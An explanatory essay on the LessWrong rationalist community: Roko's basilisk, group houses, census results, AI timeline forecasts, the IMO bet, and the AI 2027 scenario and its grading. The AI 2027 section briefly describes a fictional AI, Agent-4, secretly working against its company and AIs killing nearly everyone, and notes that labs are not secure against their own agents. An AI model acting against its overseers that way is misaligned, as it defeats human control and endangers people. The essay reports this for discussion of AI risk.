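Yudkowsky's response made the idea famous. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He didn't think the argument worked, but Roko had mentioned that somebody had nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky worried that a cleverer version might be sound. He was also furious that Roko had posted the idea on the internet while believing it could get its readers tortured.

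The ban had the opposite of its intended effect. Outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk because he had tried so hard to hide it, and members couldn't explain on their own site why they didn't believe in it. In 2014 *Slate* called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". It later appeared in a pop video and brought the singer Grimes and Elon Musk together after they both thought of the same joke about it. LessWrong now has a page that explains the episode. The basilisk does seem to have distressed a few people, including the leader of a group that later did harm, but the pseudonymous writer Gwern remarked that everyone seemed to have heard of its victims but not to know any personally.

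Members who want open discussion of race and IQ argue that banning an idea makes it more attractive, and Roko's basilisk is a good example. Their argument doesn't apply to instructions for making a virus, which people can use without being persuaded of anything. Yudkowsky treated the basilisk as if it were that kind of information, though it was just a bad argument.

### Living together

Many members in the Bay Area live together in group houses. This makes a very expensive region affordable and can help people who move there to work on AI safety quickly find friends, colleagues and a reading group. Polyamory, which means having several relationships with everyone's consent, is much more common among members than in the general population, though many are monogamous.

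The norms for personal life, like those for argument, favor saying things outright. A 2014 LessWrong essay on "tell culture" recommended that people say what they are thinking and feeling instead of hinting. A guest who is tired of a conversation might say so, add that she isn't sure why, and suggest stopping until she has worked it out. This suits people who miss hints. It also assumes that everyone is equally free to say no, which is less likely when a housemate, an employer and a partner's partner all belong to the same small circle, and falling out with one of them could mean losing both a home and a job.

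Members have also invented holidays. Raymond Arnold held the first Secular Solstice in New York in 2011 because he wanted something like Christmas that didn't require believing anything false. People sing and listen to speeches as the lights go down, and when the room is dark or nearly dark, someone speaks about death or the possible end of humanity. Then the lights come back on, and people sing about human achievements such as the eradication of smallpox.

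Petrov Day, on 26 September, honours Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. In 2019 LessWrong's moderators celebrated it by giving 125 users codes that could take down the site's front page, and nobody used one. The next year they gave codes to 270 users. One of them entered his after somebody pretending to be an administrator told him he had to, and the front page went down.

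### Working for AI companies or protesting against them

Members who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to take a job at a company that is building it. Those who take such jobs usually argue that the company would carry on without them, with less careful people in their place. They can also study the most powerful models before outsiders can, and may be present when the company makes important decisions.

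Paul Christiano's work shows why this is hard to judge. At OpenAI he helped develop a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method made language models better at doing what users ask, which helps somewhat with safety, but it also helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT. Christiano argued in 2023 that the benefits were larger than the harm from speeding up AI development. Others in the community thought the harm was larger.

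OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work out how to control superintelligence. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic, a rival founded by people who had left OpenAI over similar worries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also lost confidence in OpenAI, left the industry and later led the group that wrote AI 2027.

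Protesters think people like Leike are making the race respectable. PauseAI, founded in 2023, organises legal demonstrations, and a more radical group called Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic to demand that it stop. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind, asking only that its chief executive promise to pause if the other companies did, but neither man got what he asked for.

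Protest fits poorly with the norms for discussion because a placard is too short to include a probability or an epistemic status. Some members also worry that loud campaigns will make AI another partisan issue. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has replied that many rationalists hesitate to oppose the AI companies because their friends work there. Employees with valuable shares also have a strong reason to believe that their work does good, and a community so interested in bias should be quick to notice this.

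The two sides sometimes want the same law. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked California's governor to sign a safety bill that would have bound their employers, but he vetoed it.

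## What surveys of members show

LessWrong's users have surveyed one another since 2009. They call the survey a census, but it is voluntary and LessWrong's staff don't run it. Scott Alexander ran most of the early ones. Skyler, who organises meetups for Astral Codex Ten readers, revived it in 2022 after it had nearly died out.

The first census got 166 responses. The number grew to 1,090 in 2011 and 3,083 in 2016, then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Skyler's censuses got 186 responses in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024.

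These totals are a poor guide to whether the community has grown or shrunk, because they depend heavily on advertising. People shared the 2016 census around the blogs and social networks that rationalists had scattered to. Skyler deliberately kept his first census to LessWrong, as he explains in *2022 Survey Results*. He also estimated from karma that he was about a fortieth as well known there as Alexander. In 2023 he asked various people to mention the census on different days and watched for jumps in responses. Two podcasts together brought in about as many people as a banner on LessWrong's front page, and nothing else had a visible effect. In 2024 he had a busy December and advertised less. He planned to close the next census on 8 January 2026 and publish an analysis later that month, according to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

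### Who answers

Devoted readers are much more likely than casual ones to complete a hundred-question survey. Suppose a site has 10,000 readers, 1,000 of them devoted. If a fifth of the devoted readers and 1% of the others respond, the sample will contain 200 devoted readers and 90 casual ones. Devoted readers will then make up more than two-thirds of the sample, though they are only a tenth of the audience.

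Something like this clearly happens on LessWrong. In 2024, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27% had written a post that reached the front page. Skyler was sure the 27% figure wasn't true of users in general. A user in mainland China pointed out that some people can't answer even if they want to, because the census uses Google Forms, which the country's firewall blocks.

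Many respondents are not sure that they belong. When the 2024 census asked people whether they considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 120 said yes, 112 said "sorta" and 32 said no.

The Astral Codex Ten survey is far larger, partly because Alexander emails it to every subscriber. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let him publish their answers. Of those, 700 identified as LessWrongers or rationalists and another 2,396 said "sorta". The 700 is nearly six times the number who called themselves rationalists without qualification in LessWrong's own census. Alexander's respondents may be less involved, though. About a quarter had been to an Astral Codex Ten meetup, while 35% of LessWrong's respondents had been to a LessWrong one.

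Some answers are also jokes or mistakes. In the 2023 census, Skyler asked for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, and two people put it at about 100%. All 509 people who replied to the census's final question said they had answered honestly and accurately.

### When they expect the singularity

The census has asked about the date of the singularity for more than a decade. The median is the most useful summary because a few extreme answers always distort the mean. In 2024 the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2677.

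| Census | A quarter answered this year or earlier | Median | A quarter answered this year or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | after 2042 | 2080 | 2150 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* quotes the full question, which asks for the year by which there is an even chance of a singularity, assuming that there will be one at all. The answers are therefore not quite predictions that a singularity will happen. A member who thinks there is a 60% chance that one will ever happen could answer 2040 while believing that there is only a 30% chance of it by then. People who find the idea too unlikely can leave the question blank. About 160 of the 558 respondents in 2023 gave no usable answer, and nobody knows how many of them were sceptics and how many had tired of the survey.

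The median barely moved between 2014 and 2016, but by the 2022 census it had fallen by almost forty years. At least half of the 2022 respondents gave an earlier date than three-quarters of the 2016 respondents had. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation, especially since the 2022 census ran early in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. But the sample had also shrunk from thousands of people to fewer than two hundred, and the most committed readers may always have expected an earlier date. Separating the two effects would require following the same people over time. The median has hardly changed since the 2022 census.

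In 2023, Skyler also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do. The median answer was 2030, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 2026 to 2035. About 30 people answered 2023 or earlier, and Skyler conceded that those who thought GPT could already do this had a point, given his wording. The question doesn't appear in the results for 2022 or 2024.

The ten years between the two medians look more like Christiano's slow takeoff than the week-long one that many people associate with rationalists because of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. However, medians from separate questions can't show how long a gap any individual expects, and some members may use "singularity" for something well beyond the first superintelligence. The gap was shorter when effective altruists answered the same two questions. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, on the EA Forum, reports medians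 of 2035 for experts' tasks and 2038.5 for the singularity.

### A question that runs backwards

In the 2023 census, the median answer was a 65% probability that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, which implies a 35% chance of such a catastrophe. The item was headed "P(Global catastrophic risk)", so someone who read only the heading could mistake the 65% for the probability of a catastrophe.

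Several people complained about the heading while the census was still open. Skyler reversed the question for 2024, and the median was 30%. The 2022 question was framed in the same direction as the 2023 one, and its median of 70% also implies a 30% risk. The misleading heading therefore doesn't seem to have changed the median much, although it may have misled some respondents.

The question covers every kind of catastrophe, including pandemics and nuclear war, so it doesn't measure P(doom) from AI alone. Answers also vary widely; in 2024, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 10% or less and another quarter put it above 65%.

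### The popular image and the numbers

Only a small share of census respondents live like the rationalists in magazine articles, who share houses and partners in Berkeley and talk about AI all day. In 2023, 82.5% of respondents had never visited the Californian community in person, and 5.7% had spent years in it. When Skyler asked whether physical contact with the community was part of their everyday life apart from meetups, 73% said no and 12% said "all the time". Respondents spent a median of ten minutes a day on LessWrong.

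| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Male at birth | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Have never been to a LessWrong meetup | 61.9% | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| Prefer polyamory | 16.1% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Lean towards consequentialism | 61.7% | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| Have signed up for cryonics | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

Most respondents prefer monogamy. In 2023, 16.8% preferred polyamory, but only 7.6% currently had more than one partner. The share preferring polyamory rose to 20.4% in 2024, though chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size in samples this small.

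Many Extropians were enthusiastic about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Rationalists are still unusually interested in it. Very few have signed up, but in 2023 another 21.5% of respondents said that they would like to and hadn't got around to it. The median respondent gave it only a 10% chance of working.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents lean towards consequentialism, the view that what makes an action right is how good its results are, which fits the community's image well. But only 28% called themselves effective altruists without qualification in 2023, and the median donation to charity over the previous year was $100. The average was over $10,000, so a few people must have given a great deal. In 2024, 47% of respondents said they were not members of the AI alignment community. When Skyler asked people in 2023 to name the best and worst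 things about LessWrong, "AI content" was a common answer to both.

In 2022 he asked, "is LessWrong a cult?" Of the 169 people who answered, 10% said yes, 27% said maybe and 63% said no. Just before that, he had jokingly asked whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe and, if not, whether they were disappointed, so some of the answers about a cult were probably jokes too.

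These results are good evidence that most LessWrong readers lead fairly ordinary lives as far as the community is concerned, but much weaker evidence about the people at the centre. Only 27 respondents to the 2023 survey had spent years in the Californian community, too few to describe how people live there. Anyone who had a bad time and left is unlikely to come back every December to take the survey. And a group house could be controlling or miserable even if most readers elsewhere live ordinary lives.

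### Sex, politics and norms

The sex ratio has hardly changed since 2011, when 89% of respondents were male. The census now has separate questions on sex at birth and gender. In 2023, about 10% of respondents were cisgender women, 6% were transgender women and 5% were non-binary, so transgender women made up more than a third of the women. Around 79% of respondents were non-Hispanic white, and half worked or studied in practical computing or AI.

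The respondents are getting older. Their average age was 27.7 in 2014 and 28.1 in 2016, according to *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, and 32 by 2024. In LessWrong's early years the average stayed roughly the same, as it would if new students joined fast enough to offset the aging of existing members. The community still attracts some newcomers, and 19% of the 2024 respondents who had joined within the past year came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky finished in 2015.

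In 2023, 32% of respondents described their politics as "liberal", 25% as "libertarian" and 22% as "social democrat". Ten people out of 493 chose "conservative" and six chose "reactionary", the label closest to the neoreactionaries. In 2022, libertarians had been the largest group, with 56 people to the liberals' 45. Skyler thought "liberal" had lost answers because the form mistakenly let people write in their own label. That can't be the whole explanation, because only ten people did so, and even if all ten had been liberals, libertarians would still have led by one. With 186 respondents, it's just as likely that a different mix of people took the survey.

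Labels also leave out much of what respondents believe. The 2022 respondents strongly favoured legal abortion and open immigration, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they gave "human biodiversity", a phrase that usually refers to the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, an average of 2.9, close to the midpoint. At least a quarter rated it 4 or 5, and at least a quarter rated it 1 or 2. This view has caused the community a lot of trouble, and it divided at least the 153 people who answered.

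Members seem to like their rules for discussion. In 2023, 70% of those who rated Sabien's list of norms liked it, and Bensinger's list did equally well. Fewer than one in ten disliked either. But more than half of respondents skipped these questions, presumably because they hadn't read the lists or didn't care. Skyler later wished he had included a made-up norm as a placebo, to show how many people approve of anything that sounds like a norm. He did include a version of Sabien's list with added swearing, which 55% liked and 18% disliked.

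### Compared with people who work on AI

LessWrong's users are mostly amateurs on the subject of AI, but a 2021 survey covered people who work on it. Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

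*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* explains why the first figure might be lower. Someone who thinks that AI could go wrong even after an enormous research effort would count that danger in the second answer but not in the first. A commenter on Bensinger's results found the estimates surprisingly high compared with about fifteen earlier ones, and wondered if people had given higher answers because they knew that Bensinger was worried. More people ignored the survey than answered it, and those who ignored it could also have been less worried.

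A February 2026 survey covered 59 leaders in AI safety. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and they gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

Ordinary AI researchers are less alarmed. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Critics suspected that only a handful of researchers had answered the questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question, but that no single version had everyone's answers because AI Impacts had randomly assigned respondents to different versions.

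| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2024 | Any catastrophe that kills over 90% of people by 2100 | 30% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10% |

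The numbers in the table can't be compared directly, because each row is about something different. Each group is also self-selected. People go into AI safety because they think the danger is large, while AI researchers who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason to leave the field. Neither group's median can therefore be treated as neutral expert opinion.

The researchers also disagree with one another. In the previous survey, described in *2022 AI expert survey results*, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, and another 25% put the chance at zero. Some AI researchers and some rationalists take the danger seriously, so the main difference between the two groups is probably the share who dismiss it altogether.

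The groups differ more clearly about dates. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. Those surveyed in 2022 had said 2059, and those surveyed in 2016 had said 2061. Skyler's respondents, also surveyed in 2023, said 2030, but only for intellectual tasks, a lower bar that excludes physical work such as plumbing. Comparing the researchers with the safety leaders is less fair, because the leaders answered more than two years later and had seen much more progress.

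### What wording can do

The researchers' figure of 2047 was for machines being able to do every task. When AI Impacts asked other researchers about occupations instead, they didn't expect machines to be able to do all of them until 2116. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* points out that this makes no sense. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Perhaps people take "task" to mean something small and self-contained, and think that much of a job is something else. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, several times the gap between the researchers and LessWrong.

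The two figures for extinction have a similar problem. Researchers asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way gave a median of 5%. Those asked only about cases in which humans are unable to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second set of cases is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question, but the groups were large and random, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. A specific story about how things go wrong seems to make disaster easier to imagine.

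An even larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 about the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who filled in the blank in "1 in X" gave answers about 750,000 times lower, according to a 2025 EA Forum post on the institute's surveys. That is about one in 15 million. People who have never thought about a question may say 5% to mean "very unlikely". Rationalists practise giving small probabilities, which should make them somewhat less prone to this, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

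### Testing the respondents

A movement that teaches people to reason better should be able to show that its members do. In 2024, 74% of respondents said they were at least somewhat comfortable with calibration, which means matching how sure they are to how often they are right. Skyler has tried to test calibration and several other skills, and describes the results as a fishing expedition.

Respondents to each census estimate one obscure number, then give the probability that their estimate is within 10% of the truth. In 2023 the number was the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity, which is 185 kg. The average probability given was 22%, and about 12% of respondents were within 10%. In 2024 it was the number of connected railway stations in greater Tokyo. The average probability was 20%, so about 47 of the 240 respondents should have been within 10%, but none were.

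A single question is a poor test of overconfidence, even though these answers look overconfident, because it can mislead every respondent in the same way. Wikipedia's figure of 882 stations depends on where greater Tokyo ends and which stations count as connected, as Skyler later admitted. Some people who got the rover's weight wrong may have remembered the weight of the whole spacecraft, which was 1,063 kg at launch.

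He then scored the 80 people who had answered every suitable question in 2023, including one about whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. He used the Brier score, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. If somebody says 60% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

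The average Brier score was 0.213, where lower is better. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences did about the same, at 0.212. Those who had been in the community for more than five years averaged 0.202, but that small a gap could easily be due to chance. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. These scores don't show that members are badly calibrated, because they also depend on how hard the questions are. A person who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.24. To judge how well members forecast, Skyler would need non-rationalists' scores on the same questions, which he doesn't have.

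The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Skyler divided respondents by birth date so that nobody would see both versions of the question. Half estimated separately the chances of tariffs under Donald Trump and of spending cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting department. The other half estimated the chance of both. The average estimates were 36% for the tariffs, 23% for the cuts and 26% for the two together.

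The last number should have been no higher than 23%, and Skyler suspected that some people had committed the fallacy. The three-point excess could be due to chance, and the median was 20% both for the cuts and for the two together. But equal medians would be reasonable only if the cuts were almost certain to come with tariffs, so people probably did overestimate the combination. Respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences, which discuss the fallacy by name, gave 23% for the cuts and 19% for both. This fits the idea that reading the Sequences helps, but the groups had fewer than fifty people each, and people who finish several thousand pages about reasoning may have been careful to begin with.

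Skyler's last test was for consistency. If you would give two bicycles for a laptop, two laptops for a car and two cars for a bicycle, someone could trade with you in a circle until you had almost nothing left. Economists and philosophers call this a Dutch book. He hid four questions in the 2024 census that formed such a circle. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for LessWrong and $20,000 for five extra IQ points. They would give up 0.65 of an IQ point to use language models for a year, and they valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 months of language models.

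At $20,000 for five points, 0.65 of a point is worth $2,600, so a month of language models is worth about $217. A month of LessWrong should then be worth about $195, which is 39 times the $5 that people said they would pay. When Skyler did this calculation for each of the 73 people who answered all four questions, the typical mismatch was a factor of about 33. The most consistent person was off by a third.

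People may have had sensible reasons for these answers. They may judge a subscription by what other websites charge, and nobody has practice buying IQ points. Losing a fraction of a point might also matter less to someone than gaining five. Skyler tried again in the 2025 census, wording every question the same way and including holidays and a sports car. One respondent asked which sports car to imagine, and whether people who like their jobs could work during a holiday. Skyler replied that any car would do, as long as each person imagined the same one throughout.

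## Forecasts checked against events

Several of the dates that members and their forerunners gave for superintelligence have passed. Good thought in 1965 that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. That was also too early, though his outer limit of 2030 hasn't arrived.

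Yudkowsky was further off. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to pass human intelligence, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. A couple of years later he thought his own institute's AI would probably pass human intelligence around 2008 or 2010.

Other forecasts from the period look better now than they did then. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Shane Legg, before he co-founded DeepMind, gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2028. Bostrom's and Legg's dates are close to the 2033 that leaders in AI safety gave in 2026, but it is too early to judge any of the three forecasts correct.

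Kurzweil's record also shows the risk of letting forecasters grade their own predictions. He counted 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers from LessWrong to check the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books, and they rated fewer than half true.

LessWrong's 2023 census included a few questions that could be checked within about a year. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, and it came out in August 2025. But the question depended on what OpenAI chose to call its products. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and that o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, could do tasks that take 40 minutes. Respondents who expected a big improvement by the deadline were therefore right,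 although OpenAI didn't call it GPT-5. Respondents did better on whether anyone would stop language models from making things up, which nobody did and to which the median respondent gave a 20% chance.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky, who expected a fast one, looked for a bet that would be settled well before either takeoff. They found only one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, within the usual time limits. Christiano gave less than 8%, and less than 4% to an AI solving the year's hardest problem.

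In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up only because of a clause in his rules. In 2024 a Google system had solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved, but the rules counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and Google's system couldn't solve problem 3. It had also taken days to produce some of its answers.

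Christiano had worked out beforehand how far the result should change people's minds. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. He soon decided that even this was too strong, since neither of them had thought about the question for long. He also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

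Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, but both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have been more accurate than either of theirs. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. Christiano had warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth, because few people had yet invested in theorem-proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

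The medals weren't very informative even about mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any an AI had solved. But AI soon went far beyond school contests. In October 2026, as Mowshowitz reported, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

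### AI 2027

The community's most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The story describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Each new AI helps to build the next, and the authors estimated how much each one would speed up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms.

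| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Much of the routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Research engineering almost as good as the best humans' | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Any coding task, better than the best humans | 4 times, and 10 times by mid-year |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI research, better than the best humans | 50 times |
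| End of 2027 | Agent-5 | Superintelligence | Higher still |

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose staff find evidence in the autumn of 2027 that their AI system Agent-4 is working against them. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and its AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer system, and a handful of people end up in control of a superintelligence.

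*AI 2027* offered its dates seriously, but not quite as a prediction. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. The story kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

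### The timelines model and its critic

A statistical model published with the story forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineers, only faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human programmer. In early 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The forecasters estimated the length of task a superhuman coder would have to manage, how quickly the length AI could manage was doubling, and whether the doublings would speed up.

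The other method started from the date when AI would master a set of short research problems. The forecasters then added time for everything that makes real work harder, such as larger programs and slower feedback. Both methods assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and this length doubles every 4.5 months. Reaching tasks of 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, takes 13 doublings, which is nearly five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching 2,000 hours takes under three years, and AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months.

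In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for this acceleration. It also makes the forecast almost independent of how good AI is now, so the forecast makes little use of the data. If the AI of 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, the predicted date for year-long tasks would be more than three and a half years later under steady doubling, but only about seven months later under accelerating doubling. titotal also showed that very different curves fitted METR's few data points about equally well, and that a graph the forecasters had shared didn't match their own model.

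The authors replied in December 2025. They admitted mistakes, including the one in the graph, and replaced the model, but defended the acceleration. They argued that an AI able to do tasks of any length must at some point improve faster than steady doubling allows, because steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, which a forecaster needs to know.

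By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had concluded that forecasting from task length has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length corresponds to fully automated coding. Its members now prefer to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes them twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. He estimated that fully automated coding corresponds to a speedup of about 20 times. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to the required 19 in about 21 months.

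The first of those numbers is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, but Kokotajlo thought they were probably exaggerating. He treated 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study's results, as something like a lower bound. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.04 would lengthen the 21 months to nearly four years.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025 his median for automated coding was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Lifland was more cautious from the start. The original model put his median for the superhuman coder at December 2028, but he changed it to 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

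The forecasts have also become harder to check. Since August they have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow development and the predicted events don't happen on time, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasters were wrong.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Most of the scenario's unquantified claims about 2025 proved correct. For instance, companies sold AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while programmers quickly adopted coding agents. Some of the claims were easy to get right, such as the claim that companies would train AIs to follow a written specification, which was already true when the scenario came out.

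| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
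| China's government merges its AI companies' work | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The coding score was already 72% when the authors wrote, so it rose by less than a fifth of what they expected. How well they forecast the length of task that AI could complete depends on which of their curves one uses. Progress was 66% as fast as on the graph they had drawn wrongly, but 104% as fast as in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder by March 2027, so correcting the mistake improved their record.

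The overall figure also depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave 75% to 84%. They preferred the lower figures because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. Their worst score was for how much AI speeds up research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, before the story begins.

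In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. It thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the chapter on China much less accurate. *AI 2027* also describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff by early 2026. The project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the same level of security, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 instead of March 2027.

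The story was roughly right about the direction of events, at least up to the summer of 2026, but it predicted faster progress than occurred. Its boldest claims are about 2027.

### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

The story's main idea is the feedback loop, and researchers can now measure part of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and helping with more than 90%. Leading a quarter of the work doesn't by itself mean a large speed-up. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 35% faster.

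METR then examined Anthropic, using unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz summarises its November 2026 report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, the central estimate implies that AI was making progress at least 1.5 times as fast. This is close to the prediction in *AI 2027* that AI would make research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

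Mowshowitz thinks the report shows that events are several months ahead of the story, and he thinks a full feedback loop may be less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the most important part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

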